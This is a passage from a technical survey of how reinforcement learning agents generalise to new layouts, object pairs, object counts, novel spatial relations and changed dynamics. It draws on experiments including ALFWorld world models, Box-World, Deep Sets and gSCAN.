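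Language models can also serve as the model of the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what happens after each action in ALFWorld, a household simulator that describes rooms and events in text. Seven other language models then acted as agents in households simulated by the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues replayed the agents' actions in the real ALFWorld and compared the success rate with how often the same agents succeeded when acting there directly. The table gives averages over the seven agents.

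| ALFWorld tasks | Acting directly | Replayed from Qwen model | Replayed from Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 61.5% | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| Familiar room types, new layouts | 53.6% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| Unseen room types or layouts | 56.6% | 54.6% | 53.0% |

On the two sets of unfamiliar tasks, plans made inside the language models succeeded 94 to 97 per cent as often as direct action, about the same ratio as on the main test. Li and colleagues conclude that the models learned transferable rules and did not just memorise layouts.

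Some individual errors were larger than the averages suggest. In new layouts, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 65.0 per cent of tasks when acting directly but only 52.5 per cent when its actions from the Qwen model were replayed. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with replayed actions than with direct ones, which helped to offset this loss in the average. The world models also received a full description of each household at the start, including details hidden from the agent, such as the contents of closed drawers. The result therefore supports the claim that they can apply familiar rules to a layout they have read about, but not that they could work out an unfamiliar layout by exploring it.

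### When a larger room needs a longer plan

The 14 × 14 room in the earlier grid meets the definition of a new context, because its rules and relations are the same as in training. But it may also require a longer plan. In an empty 8 × 8 room, opposite corners are 14 moves apart, so walking to the ball and then carrying it to the box can take about 28 moves, not counting turns. In a 14 × 14 room, it can take about 52. An agent could understand the larger room and still fail because it cannot plan that far ahead.

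Small prediction errors have this effect even if the larger room is no harder to predict. If an agent's model predicts each move correctly with probability 0.99 in both rooms, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 28-move plan right about 75 per cent of the time, but a 52-move plan only about 59 per cent. A limited search can cause a similar failure. Zhao describes agents that explore a tree of imagined futures until they use up a fixed budget, then take the first action on the most promising branch. A budget large enough to find the box in a small room may run out before any branch reaches it in a large one.

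Two checks can partly separate these explanations. First, the experimenter can keep the 14 × 14 room but place the agent, the ball and the box within a few cells of each other. The room is still unfamiliar but the plan is short, so if the agent succeeds here and fails at longer distances, the size of the room alone is not the obstacle. Second, the experimenter can give a planning agent a larger search budget without changing its weights. If its success rate rises, the smaller budget was at least part of the problem.

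Zhao's two kinds of test differ in whether they can change the length of the shortest route. Turning a left-to-right layout into a top-to-bottom one leaves that length unchanged, so a drop in score between the two can't easily be explained by a longer plan. Raising the difficulty from 0.4 to 0.55 can force longer detours as well as making the layout less familiar. The tests at 0.25 are useful because their layouts are unfamiliar but should be easier to plan through. These grids are small enough for an exact algorithm to solve, so an experimenter could compute the shortest route in every layout and compare scores only between layouts with routes of equal length.

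When an agent that does not plan fails in a larger room, it is harder to tell whether the cause is the unfamiliar observation or the longer route. In an 8 × 8 room, the ball is never more than 14 moves away, so an agent trained only there has never seen a ball 20 moves away or practised a route that long.

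## Known relations between new objects

A trained agent may also have to apply a familiar relation to objects it has never placed in that relation. Suppose the agent in the ball-and-box room has learned "left of" with many pairs of objects but has never had to put a key left of a door. To follow the instruction "put the key left of the door", it must apply the relation it knows to a new pair.

The difficulty of such a test depends on which instances the experimenter withholds from training. Of the 90 possible instances of left-of among ten objects, 18 involve the key, nine with the key on the left and nine with it on the right. If the experimenter withholds those 18, the agent never practises the relation with the key. If the experimenter spreads 18 withheld instances across all ten objects, the agent can practise with the key in both positions, and only some of the key's pairings are new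 in the test. A harder test uses an object that the agent has never seen in any task.

An agent could perform perfectly in training by learning 72 separate routines, one for each trained pair, but it would have no routine for the 18 withheld pairs. To succeed on those, it must have learned something about "left of" that doesn't depend on the particular objects. If the agent is built on a pretrained language model, the experimenter also has to consider whether the withheld pairs occurred in the model's training text.

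### Lifting and placing objects

This kind of test comes from a debate about human thought. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, and researchers have argued ever since about whether neural networks have it. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested reinforcement learning agents for it in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*.

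The agent sees a simulated 3D room in first person, reads an instruction such as "lift a helicopter", and chooses among 26 actions. To find an object, the agent must come within two metres of it and keep looking at it for five time steps. To lift an object, the agent must raise it above half a metre and hold it there for two seconds. Each room contains one object that matches the instruction and one that does not, and choosing the wrong one ends the episode without reward.

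Hill and colleagues trained the agent to find and lift 31 objects, and trained it only to find 12 others, including the helicopter. When they then told it to lift those 12, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. The agent had already learned from the finding trials which object "helicopter" refers to, so only the combination of "lift" and "helicopter" was new.

Lifting relates an object to the agent, but a second experiment comes closer to a relation between two objects. The room now also contained a bed and a tray, and the agent had to put one of three smaller objects on one of them. It practised lifting all the small objects but placing only about 20 of them. When told to place ten others, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The bed and the tray were familiar from training, so the test changed only one of the two objects in the relation.

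These results are easier to achieve in a simulator than they would be with a real robot. Hill and colleagues point out that in their environment, the movements needed to lift an object do not depend on its shape. The agent can therefore use the same movements to lift a pencil or a helicopter, and mainly has to direct them at the right object. Shape matters somewhat more when the agent places an object, because the object can catch on obstacles such as the head of the bed.

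### Learning "not" from more examples

Hill and colleagues used the same kind of split for negation. "Not" is not a relation between objects, but the experiment shows how much the number of trained examples matters. The agent learned instructions such as "find a box" for every object, and "find something that is not a box" for only some of them. With the second kind of instruction, the room contained a box and one other object, and the agent earned a reward for finding the other one. The test paired "not" with eight words that had never followed it in training.

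| Words trained with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Picking one of the two objects at random would score about 0.50. After training on six words, the agent scored lower than this, and more often than not it went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not a book" as a reference to the other five trained objects, which doesn't help with a word it wasn't trained on.

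The gap between training and test accuracy fell from 60 points with six words to 13 points with 100. The 100-word result suggests that this kind of network can learn a general "not", although the agent still made the wrong choice in about a fifth of the held-out trials. From the six-word result alone, a researcher might have concluded that it cannot.

### How the agent's view affects the score

The environment can also change the result when the task stays the same. Hill and colleagues compared the placing task in a two-dimensional grid with a matching version in the 3D room. Both versions used ten objects. Each agent practised lifting and placing three of them, practised only lifting the other seven, and then had to put those seven on a bed. The table gives averages over five agents in each environment.

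| Environment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 0.99 | 0.63 |

In the fixed view, the agent sees the whole 9 × 9 grid and appears in a different part of the image each time it moves. In the centred view, it sees the 5 × 5 area around itself, so an object one cell to its right always appears in the same place. The agent can then apply what it learns about approaching an object in one corner to the other corners. Centring the view closed 20 points of the 23-point gap between the fixed grid and the 3D room.

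The centred view also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agents to develop a better memory. To check this, Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view until the whole room was always visible. The agents scored 0.64, so hiding part of the room does not explain the improvement.

Moving around may also help because it shows the agent each object from many angles. In a simpler task, the agent had to pick out objects by new combinations of colour and shape. A network that chose from a single still image was right 80 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that could move towards the objects was right every time.

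A low score on new objects is weak evidence that an agent's network cannot learn a relation in general form, because the same network placed new objects much more often when only its view changed. The number of training objects seems to matter at least as much as the view. In the 3D room, accuracy was 0.63 after practice in placing three objects, but above 0.90 in the earlier experiment with about 20. The comparison is approximate because the earlier task also included the tray.

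### Spatial relations in recent tests

Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) tested spatial relations directly in *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, with an agent whose design they adapted from Hill and colleagues' agent. The agent reads an instruction such as "green cube above blue cylinder" and must walk to whichever of four arrangements matches it. Some of the wrong arrangements show the right objects in another relation, and others show the right relation between other objects, so the agent has to use the whole instruction.

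Lin and colleagues trained agents on 4,800 instructions and held out 1,200 others. The instructions use eight prepositions, including "above", "behind" and "between". All eight occurred in training, and the held-out instructions were new only in how they combined prepositions with particular objects.

Agents that trained on all eight prepositions from the start had not learned the task after 3.5 million episodes. They scored 24.8 per cent on the held-out instructions, about what random choice among four options would give. Agents that began with two or four prepositions and added the others later did learn the task. Their training stopped once they reached 80 per cent success, and they then scored about 76 per cent on the held-out instructions. Learning the relations was therefore harder than applying them to new pairs, which lowered success by only about four points.

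The test is easier than placing objects for two reasons. The agent receives the instruction already divided into a preposition, two colours and two shapes, so it doesn't have to work out which word describes which object. The agent also only has to recognise an arrangement, not produce one.

In BabyAI, researchers typically separate training from test episodes by random seed, which does not guarantee that the test instructions contain any new combinations of words. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) instead reserved for testing every episode whose instruction contained one of a list of phrases. For each object the agent sees, their network selects one of several learned rules and a second object to apply it with. They report that it generalised significantly better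 than earlier designs, though they ran each model with only two random seeds. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists goals built from familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations as an unsolved challenge.

### New pairs of keys and locks

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Box-World, a game for testing the relation "opens". Researchers still use it, for example in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025).

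A Box-World level is a room of 12 × 12 pixels containing one loose key and several locked boxes. Each box consists of two pixels, one for the lock and one for the contents. A key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. The agent has to open the right boxes in the right order to reach the gem. It earns 1 point for each correct box and 10 points for the gem. Other boxes are distractors that lead to dead ends, and opening one loses the agent 1 point and ends the level. Since a key may fit both a correct box and a distractor, the agent has to look ahead before using it.

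The agent's network compares objects through self-attention, a method that also underlies modern language models. Early layers turn the image into a grid of locations, each described by a list of numbers that includes its coordinates. From each location i, the network computes three vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. (This "key" is a technical term and has nothing to do with the keys in the game.) It then compares every location with every other:

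wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a blue key in the game has a score of 3 with the blue lock and 0 with each of two other locks, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so aᵢ for the blue key consists mostly of information about the blue lock.

The network uses the same learned function for every pair of locations, however far apart they are. If that function has learned to detect matching colours, it can detect a match between two objects that the agent has never had to match before. Zambaldi and colleagues compared this agent with a control that instead used convolutional layers, each of which combines only neighbouring locations.

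On the training task, the agent with self-attention solved more than 98 per cent of levels and the control agent less than 75 per cent. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents, without further training, on levels where reaching the gem required a key-lock pair that had never been needed for that purpose in training. The agent with self-attention solved 97 per cent of these levels and the control agent 13 per cent.

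This is strong evidence of transfer to new instances of "opens", but not to a novel relation. In every training level, the agent had to recognise which key opened which lock. In the test, it had to do the same with another pair, and keys still opened locks of the same colour.

The withheld pairs were not entirely new either, because they had appeared on distractor paths during training. Opening one of those boxes lost the agent a point and ended the level, so an agent that memorised pairs could have learned to avoid them. That might have made the test harder, since the test required using those pairs, and it could account for part of the control agent's low score. It also makes the 97 per cent result more impressive, because the other agent used these pairs when they led to the gem, even though using them in training had always been a mistake.

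Matching colours also make the relation easy to extend to new objects. In a separate analysis, Zambaldi and colleagues replaced the colours with arbitrary codes, so that a key and its lock no longer looked alike. The attention weights still linked keys to the locks they opened, which shows that the network can learn these links from experience. But it could not infer the link for a new key and lock, because their codes would contain no information about it.

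### When the agent has to be told which objects match

An agent can apply "opens" to a new pair without practice only if it has information that the pair matches. In Box-World, the colours provide this information. In *Generalization to Novel Objects Using Prior Relational Knowledge*, Vijay, Ganesh and colleagues (2019) provided it in a separate input.

The paper tests known relations with objects that the agent has never seen. It distinguishes this problem from earlier work, which tested familiar objects and relations in new environments, with new goals or under new dynamics. The experiments used a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent pushes balls into matching buckets. In one version, the agent trained with five balls and five buckets and was then tested with five new balls and five new buckets.

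The agent also received a knowledge graph, a network of labelled links between objects. One label linked the agent to things it could push, another linked each ball to its correct bucket, and another marked obstacles. The labels were arbitrary codes, so the agent had to learn from reward what each one meant. At test time, the graph linked the new objects using the same labels. The agent solved more than 80 per cent of the test puzzles, while a standard network without the graph failed completely.

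Vijay and colleagues tested how the agent used the graph by editing the graph after training. When they removed the link between a ball and its bucket, the agent still pushed the ball but no longer took it to the right place. When they swapped the labels for the ball and the bucket, it tried to push the bucket into the ball. Another agent, trained with a graph in which every link had the same label, learned the training puzzles but failed with new objects. The agent therefore needed distinct labels to transfer what it had learned.

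The comparison with the standard network is less informative, because that network lacked information it needed. With five new balls and five new buckets, it had no way to determine which ball belonged in which bucket. Even with one ball and one bucket, where the match was obvious, it could not have learned how to respond to the new ball, because each type of object had its own input and a new ball's input was always zero in training. The experiment shows that an agent can apply a learned relation to new objects once it has been told which objects stand in that relation, but it does not test whether an agent can work that out for itself.

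### More objects than in training

A test can also add more objects of the same types. Standard networks have difficulty with this because their input has a fixed length. To test an agent on six cubes after training it on three, the experimenter has to reserve input places for the extra cubes. These places stay empty during training, so the network never learns to use them.

Deep Sets, a type of network that accepts any number of objects, avoids this problem. It processes each object xᵢ with the same function φ, adds the results, and passes the total to a second function ρ:

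output = ρ(Σᵢ φ(xᵢ))

*Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared Deep Sets, self-attention and another relational design with a standard network. The agents controlled a simulated robot arm that had to push every cube to its own target or flip every switch to its own setting. They trained with three cubes or switches and were tested with one to six. Deep Sets sums a term for each object, so the order of the objects makes no difference and a fourth cube adds another term.

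The standard network learned the three-switch task but failed completely with more switches. The other designs mostly matched or beat a hand-designed controller that dealt with one object at a time. Deep Sets usually matched the more complex designs, but self-attention did better when cubes could collide, because the position of one cube then affected how the robot could move another.

Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, obtained a very different result for self-attention. Their simulated robot had to move one selected cube and ignore the others. After training with three cubes, agents with self-attention performed worse with any other number, even a smaller one, and failed completely with more than two extra cubes. Agents that compared each object with the goal and added up the results maintained their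 performance with up to nine cubes to ignore.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the disagreement. In Zhou and colleagues' task, the network received each object together with its own target. In Mambelli and colleagues' task, the goal was a separate input, and the network had to pick out the one cube that the goal referred to. Adding cubes can make this harder for self-attention, because its weights always add up to 1. In the earlier example, a score of 3 against two scores of 0 gave the matching object a weight of 0.91. Against eight scores of 0, its weight falls to 0.72, although the match is just as good. Training only with three cubes does not push a network to compensate for this.

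Averaging causes a similar problem. Mambelli and colleagues' successful design adds up the comparisons and rescales the result to a standard range. When they used an average instead, the agents still learned the training task, but their performance declined as the number of cubes grew. Generalising to a different number of objects can therefore depend on how a network combines comparisons, as well as on whether it makes them.

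More objects can also require a longer plan. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents on Box-World levels that needed at most four boxes, then tested them on levels that needed six, eight or ten. The agent with self-attention solved more than 88 per cent at each length, while the control agent solved 5 per cent with six boxes and none with eight or ten. This is evidence that the agent with self-attention could use "opens" repeatedly over a longer sequence. Their evidence from the strategy game StarCraft II was less clear, because results varied greatly between training runs when agents trained with two soldiers had to control five. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) is a more recent paper on the problem.

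An agent may manage new combinations or larger numbers of objects, but struggle with both together. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, trained an agent in scenes with three objects to follow goals such as "grasp red cat", and held out some combinations of words. With three objects, it generalised to the held-out goals better than agents with standard networks did. Its performance on the trained goals stayed reasonable with up to ten objects, but its success rate on the held-out goals fell quickly as the number of objects grew.

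Karch and colleagues also included relations between objects, in goals such as grasping anything that started to the right of a dog. They tested these goals only on the part of the system that judges whether the agent has achieved its goal. That part scored 0.97 out of 1 on the test set, but no agent had to act on such a goal.

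## Relations that never occurred in training

An agent that has practised "left of" with 72 pairs of objects has had many chances to find out what the relation involves, even if the test uses a different pair. "Put the ball above the box" gives it no such help, because no training task depended on one object lying above another. This could simply be a harder test of the same ability, but there is an argument that it is a different kind of test:

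1. Training can teach an agent about a particular relation only through tasks that depend on instances of that relation.
2. When a trained relation turns up in a new room or between new objects, the agent has already dealt with other instances of it.
3. When a relation is novel, no training task depended on any instance of it.
4. Training has therefore taught the agent nothing about a novel relation, and whatever the agent needs to know about it must come from somewhere else.

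The difference between trained and novel relations is a matter of definition, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that training works only through instances.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a room holds a ball, a box and a key in fixed positions. An unfamiliar word names a relation between two objects, and the agent has to work out which pairs it applies to. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ordered pairs, including three that pair an object with itself, because some relations, such as "the same colour as", hold between an object and itself. The word either applies to a pair or doesn't, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations on these objects.

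If the agent has learned the answers for six of the nine pairs, three are unknown, and 2³ = 8 candidates fit everything it has seen. If it has learned none of the answers, all 512 candidates remain.

Even these numbers understate the problem, because they cover only one arrangement of the room. "Left of" and "smaller than" might apply to the same pairs of objects here but to different pairs once someone moves the objects, so an agent that knew all nine answers could still be wrong about the next room.

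### Both cases need an inductive bias

One objection is that the six known answers don't help with a new pair either. Suppose the key and the ball form one of the three open pairs. Four of the eight remaining candidates include this pair, as do 256 of the original 512. By counting alone, the agent is therefore as uncertain about the pair as it was before the six answers. It can do better only with an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some candidates over others that fit the evidence equally well. Both cases need such a bias, so the difference between them may be only one of degree.

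Both cases need a bias, as the objection says, but a bias is much more useful when there is evidence to combine it with. Suppose the agent considers only four relations: left of, right of, above and below. The ball is to the left of the box, in the same row. If the agent learns that the word applies to the ball and the box, only "left of" fits, and it can then apply the word to the key. Without an example, the agent still has four candidates and has to guess.

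Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let r be a candidate for the unfamiliar relation and D the training data. Then

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

If nothing in the training data D depends on which relation r the word names, P(D | r) is the same for every candidate relation, so P(r | D) = P(r). No amount of training changes the agent's beliefs about the new relation.

The two cases therefore provide different kinds of evidence, but they do not always differ in difficulty. An agent could succeed without any instances of a relation if its bias happens to favour the right one, while a poor bias can make an agent fail even when it has some instances, as Hill and colleagues' agent did with "not" after training on six words.

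### What an agent can learn from other relations

The calculation assumed that training on other relations gives the agent no information about the new one, which may be false. Suppose an agent has learned many relations, all of them strict orderings, such as "left of", "heavier than" and "inside". In a strict ordering, no object stands in the relation to itself, and if x stands in it to y and y to z, then x stands in it to z. The agent might then expect the next relation to be a strict ordering too. Only 19 of the 512 relations on three objects are strict orderings, so this expectation would rule out 96 per cent of the candidates before the agent had seen any instances of the new relation.

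An agent can learn from other relations what relations tend to be like, so the claim that training works only through instances is too strong. But those other relations don't identify which relation a new word names, and the 19 remaining candidates still require different actions.

The expectation helps more once the agent has seen an instance. After learning that the ball stands in the relation to the box, an agent that expects a strict ordering has 6 of its 19 candidates left, while an agent with no expectations has 256 of its 512. Training on many relations should therefore help an agent learn a new relation quickly, but it helps less with zero-shot transfer, where the agent has to act before seeing any instance.

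### Building new relations from known ones

An agent may also know all the parts of a relation that it has never needed. In the ball-and-box room, "left of" means left in the same row, so we can define "between" for objects in a row:

between(x, y, z) ⇔ (left-of(x, y) and left-of(y, z)) or (left-of(z, y) and left-of(y, x))

Here y is the object in the middle. "Between" is a novel relation if no training task required it, but an agent that knows "left of" needs only this formula to understand it.

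No formula that uses only "left of" can define "above". Flipping a map of the room from top to bottom doesn't change which objects are left of which, so any such formula gives the same result as before. But a ball that was above a box is now below it, so a correct formula for "above" would have to give a different result.

This result depends on which other concepts the agent has. If it also understands a quarter turn clockwise, it can define "above" as what "left of" becomes when the whole arrangement makes that turn. The flip no longer rules out this definition, because the flip changes clockwise into anticlockwise. The agent in the example can turn on the spot, so it may well have learned something it could use this way.

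How much information a novel relation requires therefore depends on what the agent can already represent. An experimenter may not be able to tell this from the task description, because a network can learn concepts that the description leaves out. Molineaux and colleagues define novelty by the environment, but they acknowledge that definitions based on an agent's experience can show how prepared it is for a new challenge.

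A relation can be new to an agent's tasks even though the agent could already represent it. *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (Puebla and Doumas, 2022) describes a model that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle sideways to keep a ball in play. Puebla and Doumas gave the model a fixed list of comparisons, including the horizontal and vertical positions of the paddle and the ball. Following the ball depends mostly on the horizontal comparison. If a later game depended on the vertical one, an experimenter who looked only at the earlier task might call the relation novel, although the model had been given that comparison from the start.

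### A new word is not the same as a new relation

"Put the ball above the box" contains a relation that training never required and a word that the agent has never read. Either can be new without the other:

| | Trained relation | Novel relation |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar word** | "Left of", with a new pair of objects | "Left of", but now as the agent sees it while facing right |
| **New word** | "West of", meaning the same as "left of" | "Above" |

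In the top right cell, the instruction uses a familiar word but requires an unfamiliar arrangement. When the agent faces right on the map, an object on its own left is higher up on the map, so the instruction now requires the arrangement that "above" describes.

A new word can make zero-shot success a matter of luck, however much the agent knows about the relation. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before the test to decide whether to swap the meanings of "above" and "below". Neither word occurred in training, so an agent trained from scratch behaves the same way on its first attempt in both cases. Its arrangement can be correct in at most one of them, so its average success rate across the two can't exceed 50 per cent. A larger network or more practice with "left" and "right" would not change this limit.

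The same limit applies to "west of" if the agent has never read "west" or "east". A failure on "above" is therefore no evidence that the agent can't handle the relation itself. To test the relation separately from the word, the experimenter could replace written instructions with pictures of the finished arrangement, both in training and in the test. The agent would train with pictures of the ball to the left or right of the box, then be tested with a picture of the ball above it. The picture shows the required arrangement, so success no longer depends on guessing what a word means.

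The coin-toss argument also fails if part of the new phrase is familiar. An agent that has learned "south of" and "west of" has some basis for interpreting "south-west of". If an agent is built on a pretrained language model, the whole phrase may have appeared in the pretraining text.

### Three sources of the missing information

An agent can get the information it lacks from a definition, from examples, or from feedback on its own actions.

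| Source | What the agent receives for "above" | What it must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A description in terms it knows, such as "left of, turned clockwise" | Understand the terms and combine them |
| Examples | Arrangements that someone has labelled "above" | Pick out what the arrangements have in common |
| Feedback | A reward when it makes the right arrangement | Try different arrangements and remember the results |

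Suppose again that the agent considers only left of, right of, above and below. A definition it understands, or a single example with the ball directly above the box, leaves only one candidate. With feedback alone, an agent that tries the four arrangements in random order, without repeating any, needs an average of 2.5 attempts to find the right one. An agent without memory that chooses at random each time needs an average of 4.

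The way an agent learns what a new relation means also determines which ability the test measures. If the instruction defines the relation, success on the first attempt is zero-shot transfer. If the agent learns the relation from test examples or reward, that is adaptation. When nobody states a rule, such as a new condition for opening a lock, the agent can learn it only from feedback.

### Relations made of familiar parts

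A network may not discover or use a definition even when one exists. In *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models*, Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues (2020) built ConceptWorld, an environment that generates images from logical definitions. In one experiment, they built rows of coloured squares by repeatedly applying the relation "one step to the east". They trained networks to classify images of one or two squares as all red, all blue or mixed, then tested them on rows of three, five and seven. This is supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answer for each training example, and no agent acts.

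The networks handled rows slightly longer than those in training but did worse as the rows got longer. The simplest network seemed to have learned to average the image's colours, and it labelled mixed rows as all red or all blue. In harder tests, which replaced the objects in a pattern with other familiar objects, every network did poorly even on short patterns. The networks had these difficulties even though none of the tests involved a new basic relation.

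*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) tested a new combination of directions. In its benchmark, gSCAN, a network receives a command such as "walk to the red small circle" and a description of a 6 × 6 grid, and must produce the right sequence of actions. This is also supervised learning, from more than 300,000 correct demonstrations. For one test, Ruis and colleagues removed every training example in which the target lay south-west of the agent. The network still learned to walk south, west and in every other direction.

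The paper's main network produced the correct sequence in 97.7 per cent of ordinary test examples, but in none where the target was to the south-west. A version trained with extra, artificially recombined examples also scored zero. The networks seemed to have found the target, because their attention weights pointed to the correct cell. But the agent usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. The main network brought it to the correct row or column 63 per cent of the time. The networks therefore seem to have failed at producing an unfamiliar sequence of turns, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could recognise the relation.

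In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It scored at least 99 per cent on five of the benchmark's eight tests of this kind, but still zero on targets to the south-west. The best result on those targets in their comparison was 11.5 per cent, from a more specialised network. All these networks were small by current standards and learned only from gSCAN, so the scores don't indicate how a large pretrained model would do.

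Qiu and colleagues then designed a task in which the agent has to recognise a relation between two other objects. A command might refer to "a blue square north of a red circle". The grid can contain other blue squares in different positions relative to their own reference objects, so the agent needs the relation to find the right one. They trained the agent on most compass directions but withheld all examples in which the target was north or south-west of its reference object. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct.

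| Network | Ordinary test | Target north of reference | Target south-west of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 86.5% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Transformer with cross-modal attention | 94.7% | 59.3% | 49.5% |
| Same transformer without it | 92.7% | 86.3% | 87.1% |

Cross-modal attention lets the part of the network that reads the command exchange information with the part that processes the grid. It slightly improved the ordinary score but greatly reduced the scores on withheld directions. The loss was specific to those directions, since the transformer with cross-modal attention still did better than the one without it on directions included in training, such as north-east. Qiu and colleagues suspect that cross-modal attention caused the network to fit the training examples too closely.

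South-west was missing from training in both benchmarks, yet scores ranged from zero in the original test to 87 per cent in the new task. In the original test, the agent had to produce a route never shown in training. In the new task, it had to work out which object the command meant, and Qiu and colleagues did not withhold any direction of travel from training. Success therefore depends partly on whether the agent has to recognise a relation or act on it.

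The new task is also easier than a test of an entirely novel relation, because "north of" is "south of" with the objects swapped, and training included "south of". The same is true of south-west and north-east. The withheld phrases consist of words that occurred in other phrases, such as "north east of" and "south of". Scores above 80 per cent show that a network can recombine familiar words and directions, but they don't show that it can handle a relation without related training.

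Withholding a relation tests generalisation only if the agent needs that relation to succeed. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that many gSCAN commands contain unnecessary words. In the gSCAN test that withheld the phrase "yellow square", the agent needed both the colour and the shape in only 62.7 per cent of examples. Their own benchmark adds distractor objects that match only part of a command, so an agent that ignores a relation is likely to choose the wrong object. ReaSCAN uses six relations, including "in the same row as" and "inside of", and one group of its tests combines objects and relations that never occurred together in training. Those tests resemble Lin and colleagues' held-out instructions, which used only prepositions the agent had practised.

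### Learning from a few examples

Another gSCAN test measured learning from a few examples of the word "cautiously", which tells the agent to look both ways before each step. The word describes a way of moving rather than a relation between objects, but the network still has to work out an unfamiliar concept. Ruis and colleagues included between 1 and 50 demonstrations in the training data and tested the network on other commands containing the word.

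| Demonstrations of "cautiously" | Correct action sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4.6% |

Qiu and colleagues' transformer also scored zero after one demonstration. But it brought the agent to the correct cell 98 per cent of the time, so it followed the rest of the command and failed only on the new word. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) still described this test as unsolved by earlier work.

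The training method may explain much of the failure. Even 50 demonstrations are a tiny part of a training set of more than 300,000, so training that gives every example equal weight does little to adjust the network to them. The networks also had no practice in learning new words from a few examples. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has learned many relations in sequence and might have become better at learning new ones.

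Reinforcement learning could add feedback from failed attempts, which gSCAN's demonstrations don't provide. Ruis and colleagues planned a reinforcement learning version but thought it unlikely to improve learning from few examples.

### Learning from reward

Reward can help an agent choose among relations it already has. Puebla and Doumas's model starts with no rules for any action in Breakout. It records how much reward follows each action for each value of each comparison on its list. After at least 100,000 observations, it adds a comparison to an action's rules if a statistical test shows that the comparison helps predict reward.

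How Puebla and Doumas expressed the relations affected their model's results. One version of the model received separate true-or-false facts, such as whether the paddle was to the right of the ball. Another received a single comparison whose value was more, same or less. After two million training steps, eight of ten runs with the three-valued comparisons reached an average score above 50, but only three of ten runs with the true-or-false facts did. Both versions could express the same information, so the difference shows that learning from reward picks out useful relations more reliably when they are expressed in some ways than in others. Neither version could invent a relation that its designers had left out.

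Puebla and Doumas also describe an earlier model, DORA, which learned to play Breakout and then played Pong without further training. The paddle moves sideways in Breakout but up and down in Pong, so a strategy of following the ball has to use a vertical relation in place of a horizontal one. DORA made this substitution by analogy. It had learned a large set of relations before it played either game, and the researchers had selected a few for it to use. DORA had therefore already learned the vertical relation, though it may not have used it in a game before.

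Nikulin and colleagues came closer to testing whether an agent can learn a novel relation from reward. They withheld certain goals from training, such as placing one object above another, and used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks to make it better at learning new ones. The agent's network has a memory that lasts across trials, so it can use the result of one attempt to choose the next. If practice with many relations makes a new one easier to learn, this kind of training should help. But the gap between training and test scores remained large across 4,096 test tasks and three training runs.

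Part of the gap may come from a longer search. Each task in the simplest set contains three distractor objects, so when a goal involves two objects, the agent has five to choose from, which form 10 possible pairs. If the goal is only to bring two objects together, the agent just has to find the right pair. If the goal also specifies a side, each pair has four possible arrangements, so there are 40 to try. An agent that placed the right pair together on a random side would still succeed about a quarter of the time.

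The change in score over the 25 trials would help separate these explanations. An agent that is learning the relation should improve as it rules out arrangements, even if it starts badly. An agent that has found the right pair but keeps ignoring the side should stay near the score it would get by placing the objects at random.

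## Changed dynamics: the same action with a different result

An agent can correctly identify the arrangement of objects it has to produce and still fail because its actions have different effects than they did in training. In the ball-and-box example, each step on the altered floor moves the agent two cells, so a route learned in training ends in the wrong place.

Formally, the dynamics have changed if

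p_train(s′ | s, a) ≠ p_test(s′ | s, a)

for some state s and action a that can occur in the test. Wibowo and colleagues restrict the comparison in this way because a change in situations that never arise does not alter the interaction. If the floor were different only in one corner and the agent never went there, its score would be no evidence of how it copes with the new floor. An experimenter can check for this by counting how often the agent meets an altered transition.

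### Changed magnitudes and changed rules

Some changes alter a number in the transition law but not its form. If an object falls freely for a short time τ, its upward velocity v becomes v′ = v − gτ, where g is the strength of gravity. Halving g changes every result, but the formula stays the same. Friction, mass, motor strength and the number of cells an agent moves per step can be changed similarly.

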